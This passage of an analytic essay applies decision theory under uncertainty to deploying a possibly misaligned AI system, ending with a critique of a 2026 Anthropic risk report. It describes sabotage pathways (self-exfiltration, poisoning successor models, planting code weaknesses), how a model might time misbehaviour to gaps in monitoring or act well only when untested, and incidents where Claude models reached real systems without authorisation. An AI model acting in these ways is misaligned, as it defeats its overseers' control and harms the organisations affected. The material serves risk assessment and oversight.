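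Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it will not. Whatever remains between the sum of these two certainties and one is ignorance. Belief is the certainty that the catastrophe will happen, and plausibility is one minus the certainty that it won't. An analyst who considers an expert only 30% reliable can multiply both certainties by 0.3 and count the rest as ignorance. An expert who was 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of none would then count as 6% certain of catastrophe, 24% certain of none and 70% ignorant.

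These questions could show the source of a disagreement. In one study, sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have found the evidence for catastrophe equally strong.

| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

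If these were their answers, the groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they did not know. Lohn does not claim they were, and the reasons the groups gave suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

The last column depends on Lohn's formula, which divides the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties and can give odd results when ignorance is large. The advisers' range for p, from one in a million to 0.2, corresponds to a certainty of misalignment of 0.000001, a certainty of alignment of 0.8 and ignorance of about 0.2. The formula turns this into a probability of 1.25 in a million, at which the developer should choose D. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two possibilities would give 10%, at which the developer should choose S.

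Combining experts' estimates raises similar problems. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and calculates the combined result under different assumptions about what they think of the remaining 85% and 80%.

| What the remainder means | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
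| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with experts 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Same | Yager's rule | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Same | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

In the second and third rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 (0.15 × 0.20) and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.68 (0.85 × 0.80). The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the other weights, which gives catastrophe 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Both rules treat the experts as independent sources of evidence, so when two experts each think catastrophe unlikely, the combined weight on it is lower than either expert's. Logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging, suits experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently, which is probably closer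 to the situation in AI, where experts read much of the same research.

If these figures were about misalignment and the developer used the plausibility as the upper limit for p, maxmin expected utility would recommend S in the second and third rows and W in all the others, although neither expert went above 20%. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always limits on a probability when experts conflict, and the brief does not offer a rule for turning them into decisions. Lohn does expect that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so motivate more aggressive policy.

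Lohn concedes that the variety of methods, and the paradoxical results some of them give, are an important shortcoming. Experts would still be trying to quantify something nobody can know, and they have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. The extra questions are useful even without the arithmetic, because an adviser who puts p at one in a million would have to explain whether there is strong evidence that the system is aligned or just little evidence that it is not.

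### Choices made one after another

The best-known objection to imprecise probabilities concerns a series of choices. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga accepts that imprecise probabilities are intuitively appealing. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, no single number seems right for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. But Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability anyway.

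Suppose someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain, one immediately after the other. You know both are coming, and you will learn nothing about the weather in between.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 |

Refusing both bets is a mistake, because accepting both guarantees $5. Anyone with a precise probability will accept at least one, since they accept A if they think the chance of rain is below 60% and B if they think it is above 40%. But if your range is 10% to 80%, the expected value of A could be as low as −$5 and that of B as low as −$7.50. If you evaluate each bet separately, you should refuse both under maxmin expected utility, and you may refuse both under E-admissibility.

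One of several solutions Elga considers is to bet according to the midpoint of your range, 45%, but someone willing to use exact betting odds has little reason to object to an exact probability. The same objection applies to a developer who uses a fixed Hurwicz weight, since choosing that weight in the two-state table amounts to choosing a value of p. A defender of the weight can answer that it expresses caution rather than a belief about the system.

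You could also refuse A and plan to accept B. Elga replies that if you care only about money, B offers the same gains and losses whether or not you were offered A first, so rationality cannot require you to accept B in one case and not the other.

Levi had already answered a similar worry by saying that someone who expects both choices should consider them together. This works for maxmin expected utility if you look ahead and count the bets you already hold. If you accepted A, you would also accept B, because the two together guarantee $5 while A alone could have an expected value of −$5. If you refused A, you would refuse B too and end up with nothing. You can foresee this, so you accept A. You also treat B the same way whether you refused A or were never offered it, so Elga's objection to planning does not apply.

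Other philosophers have defended imprecise probabilities against Elga. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with such probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's conclusion does not follow if an imprecise probability is a case of vagueness.

### When more information makes the range wider

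Looking ahead does not solve a related problem called dilation, in which new evidence widens the range of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose everyone agrees that p is exactly 50%. The expected value of S is then 10, so the developer would deploy with heavy safeguards. A free test now records whether the system says it suspects it is being tested. Half of aligned systems say so. Among misaligned systems, the share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, because nobody knows whether they tend to voice their suspicions or hide them.

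Whether the system voices suspicion or stays silent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of misalignment between 17% and 64%. At 64% the expected value of S is −10, so a developer using maxmin expected utility would withhold the system after either result. A developer who foresees this would give up as much as 10 units to avoid a free test. A developer who maximizes expected value with a single set of probabilities never expects free information to make them worse off, because they can always ignore it.

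The problem arises partly because the two ranges omit a connection between the results. If 90% of misaligned systems voice suspicion, silence is reassuring. If only 10% do, silence is worrying and suspicion is reassuring. No single assumption makes both results worrying, but after seeing the result, the developer adopts whichever assumption makes it look worse.

The developer could avoid the problem by choosing a plan before the test. Deploying with heavy safeguards regardless of the test result has an expected value of 10 under every assumption, while any plan that depends on the result could have a negative expected value. But the developer must then stick to the plan after the test, even though the rule will recommend withholding the system. Sticking to the plan is easier for a company that has published its release criteria in advance than for a person who can quietly reconsider.

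E-admissibility, by contrast, permits both S and W after either result. A developer who follows it may still deploy and so has no need to avoid the test, though the rule also allows the developer to change plans. A better remedy in practice would be to find out how misaligned systems behave in such tests, for example by training some to have hidden goals. If researchers learned that 40% to 60% of misaligned systems voice suspicion, the range after either result would shrink to 44% to 55%, and maxmin expected utility would recommend S again.

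## What does robust decision-making add?

The rules discussed so far rank a fixed list of options. In robust decision-making, analysts test options across many plausible futures and look for those that perform acceptably in most of them. They also study how each option fails and try to improve it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the method around 2000, and planners have since applied it to problems such as water supply and flood risk.

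### Running the analysis backwards

Policy analysts usually start with a forecast and then look for the option that would be best if the forecast were right. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act". They argue that when a forecast is uncertain, people either get stuck arguing about it or trust it too much and choose a plan that fails when events turn out differently. Robust decision-making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail. It has four steps:

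1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, their options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run each option through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. Each set of assumptions counts as one plausible future.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures in which an option succeeds from those in which it fails.
4. Everyone uses this information to revise the options and compare what remains.

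The cycle repeats until the participants settle on a plan.

RAND used this method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 futures, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. These failures occurred only when there was less rain, less of that rain reached the groundwater, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

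The analysts then tested a version with the same early investments, in which the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it passed a set threshold. This reduced the number of high-cost futures to about 30. The adaptive plan that the agency eventually chose included some additional early investment and failed in 25 futures.

Under maximin, the agency would have judged each plan by only the most expensive of its 200 futures. Robust decision-making aims for acceptable results in as many futures as possible, so it can favour a plan that does badly in a few.

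### Two unknowns instead of one

Testing many assumptions can also show that people have been arguing about the wrong one. In 2007 the US Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee that helped insurers pay for very large terrorist attacks. RAND analysts varied 17 assumptions to find out when the guarantee would save taxpayers money. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to cover. Two government bodies had assumed that Congress would cover none, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about Congress would have reversed this conclusion.

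The developer's table contains a similar assumption, that a misaligned system would cause a loss of only 60 units under heavy safeguards (S). The next table varies both that loss and p, the probability of misalignment. The break-even probabilities come from the same calculation as before.

| Loss under S if the system is misaligned | Values of p at which S is best |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2% to 57% |
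| 600 | 0.2% to 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| 8,000 or more | None |

If heavy safeguards either hold the loss to 60 or fail completely and allow a loss of 10,000, an average loss of 5,000 implies that they fail about half the time. At that failure rate, the lower limit only doubles, but the upper limit falls by a factor of 36. The choice between ordinary safeguards (D) and heavy ones (S) therefore depends mainly on p, while the choice between heavy safeguards and withholding the system (W) depends just as much on how well the safeguards work. The pessimistic adviser, who puts p at 0.2, should prefer S to W only if the average loss is below 320 units, which requires the safeguards to fail less than about 2.6% of the time. The optimist should choose D however well heavy safeguards work, so evidence about them matters only to people who already think misalignment is fairly likely.

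A small version of the full method would test the options in 15 futures, each combining a value of p with a value of the loss under S. The table shows which option has the highest expected value in each future and, where that isn't S, how much lower S's expected value is.

| Probability of misalignment | Loss of 60 | Loss of 600 | Loss of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | D (S is 20 behind) | D (20) | D (20) |
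| 0.1% | D (10) | D (11) | D (15) |
| 1% | S | S | S |
| 10% | S | S | W (428) |
| 20% | S | W (56) | W (936) |

Suppose an option is acceptable if it comes within 25 units of the best one. S is then acceptable in 12 of the 15 futures, D in 6 and W in 4. W would be the maximin choice, because its lowest expected value in any future is 0, compared with −936 for S and −1,920 for D.

The three futures in which S fails all combine a high probability of misalignment with weak safeguards. As in the water plan, neither condition alone is enough to cause failure. The developer could now return to the first step with a better option, such as stronger safeguards or a release it can stop early.

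### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory is also a method for finding robust options, but it starts from a best guess. As its founder, Ben-Haim (2010), explains, the decision maker sets a minimum acceptable result and asks how wrong the guess could be before each option fell below it. The option that tolerates the largest error is the most robust. For example, suppose the developer's best guess for p is 0.1%, the loss under S is 60, and the developer requires an expected value of at least 50. D meets this requirement until p reaches about 0.5%, and S meets it until p reaches about 21%, so S is more robust. If the developer required at least 85, only D could meet it, and only while p stayed below about 0.15%. Info-gap theory also measures "opportuneness", which is how wrong the guess would have to be for an unusually good result to become possible.

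Ben-Haim distinguishes info-gap theory from maximin, which cannot be applied until someone decides how bad things could get. The mathematician Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, replies that info-gap's robustness calculation is itself a form of maximin, because it finds the worst result within a given distance of the guess. He adds that it tests only the area around the guess. When uncertainty is deep, the guess may be far off, and an option that is robust near it may be fragile elsewhere. Ben-Haim answers that the area can expand without limit, but the expansion stops for each option at the first failure, so the calculation ignores how the option performs further away. This matters little in the developer's table as long as p is the only unknown, since no option improves as p rises, but it could matter a great deal with several unknowns.

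### Is robust satisficing a good rule?

Researchers who use robust decision-making often present it as an aid to discussion that leaves the final choice to the participants. But it also suggests a decision rule, called robust satisficing, which is to choose the option that performs acceptably across the widest range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether this rule is reasonable. They point out that the method is too new to have a record of success in long-term policy, so for now the rule has to be defended on theoretical grounds.

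Mogensen and Thorstad begin their case for robust decision-making by arguing that relying on a best guess is dangerous, because an option that is best at the guessed probability may be disastrous at others that the evidence does not exclude. A developer who guessed that p was 0.1% would choose D, which has an expected value of −910 if p is really 10%. They think some rules for ranges of probabilities have a related fault. Maxmin expected utility and the Hurwicz mixture ignore how an option performs between the extremes of the range, and E-admissibility lets a single probability justify an option.

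The difficulty is that robust satisficing requires a way to measure how wide a range of futures is. Counting futures gives each equal weight, which looks like giving each an equal probability. Savage argued that anyone who assigns probabilities to different values of a probability can average those values into a single probability. In the 15 futures above, giving the five values of p equal weight implies an overall p of about 6%.

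An equally natural choice of futures can change the result. Most of the values in the table are near the bottom of their ranges. Suppose the developer instead spaced them evenly, with p at one in a million, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and the loss under S at 60, 2,530 and 5,000. By the same 25-unit standard, W would be acceptable in 8 futures, S in 7 and D in 3. The rule would then favour withholding the system, although the ranges and payoffs are unchanged.

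A possible reply is that the weights are not probabilities. If the evidence supports only a range for p, no single value in that range is correct, so a value's weight is not the probability that it is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this fully answers the objection, because researchers in the field often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct value exists. The reply is also much weaker when the futures are possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is real. It could help with p but not with the strength of the safeguards, which is a fact about the world.

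The developer can avoid counting futures by using the thresholds, which do not depend on how many futures anyone samples. They show that S is the wrong choice for someone who believes both that p is above 12% and that heavy safeguards would allow a loss of 600. The developer still has to judge whether those beliefs are reasonable.

Another question is why the rule should count the futures in which an option is acceptable rather than those in which it is best. Mogensen and Thorstad compare futures to voters. If each future votes only for its best option, similar options can split the vote. In the original 15 futures, D and S are each best in six and W in three. If the developer divided S into two almost identical versions, each best in three futures, D would win. If each future instead approves every acceptable option, both versions of S keep S's votes and still beat D. This supports approval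 voting over voting for a single favourite, but Mogensen and Thorstad note that other voting methods might be better.

The result also depends on what counts as acceptable. Robust decision-making often uses regret, the shortfall from the best available option, partly so that a choice will not look foolish afterwards. But adding an option can then change which of the existing ones are acceptable, which is also a problem for minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially for global catastrophes, because an event that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

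With a fixed standard, the developer's choice depends heavily on where the standard is set. If an expected value of zero is acceptable, W passes in all 15 futures and S in 12, so the developer should withhold the system. If the minimum is 50, S passes in 10 futures, D in 6 and W in none. To choose the standard, the developer must therefore judge how much it cares about gains above a safe minimum, which is the same judgment that Rawls's conditions required.

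People can use robust decision-making and still accept expected value as an ideal. The essay *How to think about an uncertain future* argues that expected value calculations are often the wrong tool when uncertainty is high, because they give a false impression of precision and distract from unknown risks. But it takes no position on whether the best decision is the one with the highest true expected value.

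### What is more information worth?

The water agency's plan improved mainly because the agency could learn and change course. The developer can calculate what such learning is worth. Suppose p is 0.1, the average of the two advisers' estimates, and the loss under S is 60. Without more information, the best option is S, with an expected value of 66. A developer who could find out for certain whether the system was misaligned would choose D if it was aligned and W if it was not. The expected value would then be 90 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0), so this knowledge is worth 24 units, compared with 10 units for learning which adviser was right.

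The same knowledge is worth only about 0.01 units to the optimist and 28 to the pessimist. It is worth most when the safeguards are weak. If the loss under S is 5,000 and p is 0.1, the developer would have to withhold the system without certainty, so certainty is worth 90 units.

Real tests are worth much less than knowing for certain whether the system is misaligned. With p at 0.1 and the loss under S at 60, the stronger test from earlier, which 10% of misaligned systems pass, is worth about 4.7 units, because the developer would use heavy safeguards after a pass and withhold the system after a failure. The weaker test, which 90% of misaligned systems pass, is worth nothing here, because the developer would choose S even after a failure.

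### Releasing a system in stages

Developers can also learn from a limited release. A staged deployment begins with a few users or permissions and expands only if things go well. The developer needs to agree in advance on triggers, which are results that will lead to a pause or withdrawal.

Suppose the developer first releases the system with heavy safeguards to a tenth of its intended users. If monitoring shows that it is misaligned, the developer withdraws it. Otherwise, the developer releases it to everyone else with ordinary safeguards. Benefits and losses are proportional to the number of users. An aligned system brings 98 units (8 from the trial and 90 afterwards), while a misaligned one causes a tenth of the usual loss under S before the developer withdraws it. The table compares this plan with the best fixed choice when p is 0.1.

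| | Loss of 60 under S | Loss of 5,000 under S |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed choice | 66 (S) | 0 (W) |
| Staged, warning comes in time | 87.6 | 38.2 |
| Staged, all the harm comes before the warning | 82.2 | −412 |
| Staged, misaligned system behaves well until the trial ends | −812 | −812 |

When the warning comes in time, the staged plan beats every fixed choice, because the developer gets most of the benefit of D if the system is aligned and avoids most of the loss if it is not. When safeguards are weak, the staged plan makes it worthwhile to release a system that the developer would otherwise have to hold back.

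The advantage disappears if serious harm is irreversible and happens early, because even a small release could cause most of the damage. At p = 0.1, the staged plan is better than withholding the system only if the loss before withdrawal is below 882 units. The water agency had an easier problem, because shortages develop over years and it could respond gradually.

The last row of the table describes a trial that gives no warning, because the misaligned system behaves well until the developer relaxes the safeguards. If the loss under S is 60, the developer should relax them after a quiet trial only if the trial would expose more than about 98% of misaligned systems. If it would expose 90%, the developer should keep the heavy safeguards for everyone. The staged plan is then worth about 71 units, only slightly more than the 66 from choosing S at the start.

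*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a similar idea in a simulation of an organisation that delegates decisions to an AI system. The policy gave the system less authority when evidence about its behaviour worsened and more when the evidence improved. This policy could protect the organisation from a failing system without permanently giving up the benefits of a reliable one. Such a policy would work less well against a system that deliberately hid its goals.

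### Applications to AI policy

Robust decision-making has had few applications to AI so far. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 forum post, says its writer has seen no computer modelling of this kind in the field. There is at least one example in economic policy. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of simulated futures, which varied in how fast automation spread and how much it raised productivity. Its measures included growth, inequality and regret.

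All the best-performing policy combinations strongly encouraged improvements to tasks that machines already do, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality. The study suggests pairing this with moderate limits on automating new tasks. Fewer policies worked when the growth target was higher, and their success depended more on how the technology developed. The study concerns jobs and income, so its results do not show how to manage misalignment.

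*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), another RAND study, estimates the cost of forgoing autonomous AI agents until 2045. To justify that choice, safety and other benefits outside the model would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. This is a rough guide to what W could cost if a whole society chose it, though the figure depends on uncertain growth forecasts.

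Simpler exercises use only a few futures. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations considered two very different scenarios for AI and the economy. They then looked for actions worth taking in 2026 whichever came true.

The closest application to misalignment is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis. The researchers collected scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological or cyber attacks. They chose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood, for example by including cases with and without AI systems that improve themselves. They then rated whether each government capability would be useful, available in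 time and irreplaceable in each scenario, how effective it would be, and what side effects it would have.

Several decision rules gave similar rankings, and most put setting up a coordinated response across institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. These included a "no-regret" rule, which favoured actions likely to help without serious side effects. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, institutional coordination qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain a deployed system qualified in 32%, the highest share. If the pattern holds, governments could start on coordination before agreeing on how likely a crisis is or how cautious to be.

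Preparation mattered most in loss-of-control scenarios. Some of these required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking just one could make the response fail. But the evidence is thin, because Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they say they do not hold strongly to the results. Their method also does not specify what should trigger government action.

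They also face the problem of choosing which futures to count. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit such bias by deciding in advance how their scenarios should differ. They acknowledge that treating all scenarios equally is not neutral, because the choice of scenarios then implicitly weights the futures. Explicit weights would require the predictions they were trying to avoid.

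## Which rule do AI developers and governments follow?

AI developers and governments rarely name a decision rule, but readers can infer one from the harms they count, the evidence they ask for and how they respond. Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment as an expected value, but rates the terms in words rather than numbers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mostly on capability thresholds, which don't require an estimate of p, the probability of misalignment. European law combines probability with severity, while American federal agencies weigh costs against benefits. California mainly requires developers to disclose their own reasoning.

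### Anthropic's formula

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Its section on misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. It considers the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with those systems, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later disaster more likely.

The company defines this risk as the total catastrophic harm that it expects misaligned computations to cause despite the safeguards. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. One model can therefore be misaligned in some situations and not in others, whereas the developer's table treats the whole system as either aligned or misaligned.

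Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research, sabotage particular safety projects, plant weaknesses in code for later models to use, or poison those models' training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or run unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic argues separately that the risk is low from unlisted pathways and from people who deliberately make a model misaligned.

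For the listed pathways, it adds up three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that appear across a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown kinds that appear only in narrow circumstances ("context-dependent"). Each contributes

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

The ratings that Anthropic gives these terms are verbal.

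| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low, counting its probability | Likely |

Most of these ratings depend on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate them. In tests, the models did badly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. If the claim is true, the company would probably have detected a badly misaligned model, so the lack of such a finding is reassuring. If the claim is false, the lack of a finding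 shows little, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail too.

The company bases its rating of "very unlikely" on four arguments, each of which supports a weaker rating on its own. Experience with earlier models suggests that undetected pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", because the results were conspicuous. The company also thinks it somewhat unlikely that its actual training produced such misalignment, and its alignment assessment supports a rating of "unlikely".

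Four moderate arguments can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they are largely independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at even, two of the arguments each divide them by five, and the other two each divide them by two. Together they reduce the probability to about 1%. If all four amount to the same observation, that nobody has detected misalignment in a model, only the strongest should count, and the probability is about 17%. The argument from earlier models and the alignment assessment both assume that misalignment would have been visible, so they overlap at least partly.

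The claim that safeguards will probably prevent harm also depends on several steps: a misaligned model would have to try repeatedly, some attempts would happen where the company monitors, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the rest. If monitoring catches one attempt in eight, the chance of catching at least one is 74% after ten attempts and 98% after thirty, but only 12.5% if a single attempt is enough to cause harm. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic similarly found strong reassurance against plans that require long, reliable and hidden effort, but less against harm from one-off actions.

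The calculation also assumes that a model cannot time its misbehavior to avoid monitoring. Anthropic monitors some internal use completely and samples other use. It excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring but logs most of that use. Researchers review about 50 of the most suspicious records by hand each week. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

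### What "very unlikely" could mean

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity. Any harm must come from misalignment that is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or context-dependent, so the parts always add up to the total. He agrees that the formula is true but does not know how anyone would measure its terms.

Splitting risk into p × c can help people find where they disagree, but an identity like this provides no evidence that the total risk is small. Whether it is small depends entirely on the ratings, and institutions use the same words for different probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk.

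An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose unknown pervasive misalignment would cause 10,000 units of harm without safeguards and 40% of that with them, and the other two kinds of misalignment add 14 units in total.

| Probability of unknown pervasive misalignment | Total expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 |
| 1% | 54 |
| 10% | 414 |

All three probabilities are "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale. A system with benefits of 100 units would be worth releasing in the first two cases but not in the third.

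Mowshowitz also disputes the rating of "somewhat likely" for safeguards against pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, the company's tests have already failed, so its safeguards probably have too. His point about the formula is correct, because the unmitigated fraction has to apply to the cases in which misalignment has occurred.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the claim about covert capabilities is wrong. If the claim is right, the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment is 0.1% and safeguards leave 40% of the harm. If it is wrong, the probability is 5% and safeguards leave 90%. The overall probability of misalignment is then 0.59%, and 85% of that comes from the case in which the claim is wrong. If misalignment occurs, safeguards therefore leave an average of 82% of the harm, which makes the expected harm about 49 units out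 of 10,000. Using 45%, the average fraction left across the two cases, would give only about 27 units because it ignores that misalignment is more likely when the claim is wrong.

The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment may also be less useful than it looks. Mowshowitz points out that a model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model would behave well in every test and badly in much of its real use.

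His other main objection is that the eight pathways may not cover all the danger. Someone who lists eight threats and prepares for each has shown only that those eight are under control. The list would be good evidence about unforeseen threats if it resembled a "held out test set" that the company had not prepared for, but the company designed its defences around these threats. As Dung observed of similar arguments, a list of routes to disaster gives only a lower bound on the risk if any route is missing. Anthropic defends the list by saying that it searched carefully and these are the possibilities it found.

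Mowshowitz discusses a recent case in which failures at OpenAI led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He describes most of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's training process, as incidental to what the AI was trying to do. Such a case can be hard to classify under Anthropic's threat model, which covers misaligned actions with harmful side effects but excludes "honest mistakes".

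Mowshowitz found the arguments weaker than he had expected. He assumed they were the best the company had, so reading them slightly lowered his confidence that the risk is low. He still considers catastrophe in the near term unlikely, but he would lean towards rating the risk "medium", a term as undefined as the rating he criticises.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's earlier assessments all rated the risk "very low", with small variations.

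| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Very low (first published as "low") |
| August 2026 | Low |

The October rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In June, the document that accompanied Mythos 5 listed the risk as "low" in its summary but "very low" in its detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, the official rating was "low".

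Anthropic also changed its definition of the risk it was assessing. In February, it included "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm, but by April it had excluded honest mistakes. A narrower definition should make the risk smaller if nothing else changes, so the rise in August may be larger than it appears from the labels.

The company attributed the rise to increased uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

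Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth in a group of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic had started looking only after the events at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz takes this delay as evidence against the company's confidence that it would notice misbehaviour. The wider search gives some reassurance that such cases are rare, but it was done after they had already happened.

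Raising a rating while still accepting the evidence for the old one could reflect ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. It could also follow from ordinary expected-value reasoning, because greater uncertainty about a very small probability usually raises its average.

Suppose the company's best guess for p is 0.1%. It gives this guess a 50% chance of being right, and gives a 25% chance each to p being half as large and twice as large. The average is about 0.11%. After the incidents, 0.1% is still its best guess, but it thinks the error could be a factor of ten in either direction. With the same chances, the average is now 0.30%, because the higher value raises the average far more than the lower value reduces it. With the payoffs in the developer's table, the break-even probability is about 0.2%, so the best choice would change from ordinary safeguards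 (D) to heavy ones (S). The evidence would still "support" the old figure in the sense that 0.1% remained the most likely value.

Raising the rating would be ambiguity aversion if the average probability had stayed the same. For example, a company might first be sure that p is 0.1%, then come to think that p is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%. The average is still 0.1%, so under expected value the rating should not change. A company that raised it anyway, and was willing to pay more for safeguards as a result, would be averse to the ambiguity itself.

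Anthropic gave neither an average nor a range, so outsiders cannot be certain which rule it followed. Expected value is the more natural reading, because the company defines risk as expected harm and because the incidents were evidence about how its models behave and how well it monitors them. A change of label is also weak evidence of the company's attitude to uncertainty. What it was prepared to give up would be better evidence.

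Mowshowitz notes a simpler reason for the new rating. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk cannot be lower because it includes that risk. If Anthropic uses its rating terms consistently, it could not have rated the overall risk "very low", whatever it thought about the incidents.

### How Anthropic decides whether to proceed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. In February, the company concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It also used expected harm to gauge the size of the threat. If AI sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, for instance by raising its probability from 2% to 3%, the company would count the expected harm of sabotage as about half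 the expected harm of the catastrophe at its original probability.

This is expected value reasoning without the numbers. February's test relied on the risks being low and on the good the company could do by staying among the leading developers, such as making safety practices cheaper for others to adopt. The company didn't express the risks and benefits in common units, so nobody else can check how close the comparison was. In the developer's table, S passes a cost-benefit test against withholding the system (W) at any p below 57%, but this shows only that releasing the system is better than withholding it. Showing that the safeguards are strong enough requires comparing different levels of safeguards.

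The same policy contains a much more precautionary standard, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Once a widely used AI system could plausibly, if directed to do so, carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe, the developer should make a strong argument that this will not happen. The test for when the standard applies assumes misalignment, since it depends on what the system could do if it had that goal. The developer then bears the burden of proof, as under strong precautionary principles. At first the argument can rest on what the system is unable to do, but later it will probably also need evidence about the system's inclinations, and so an estimate of p.

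Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment because, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

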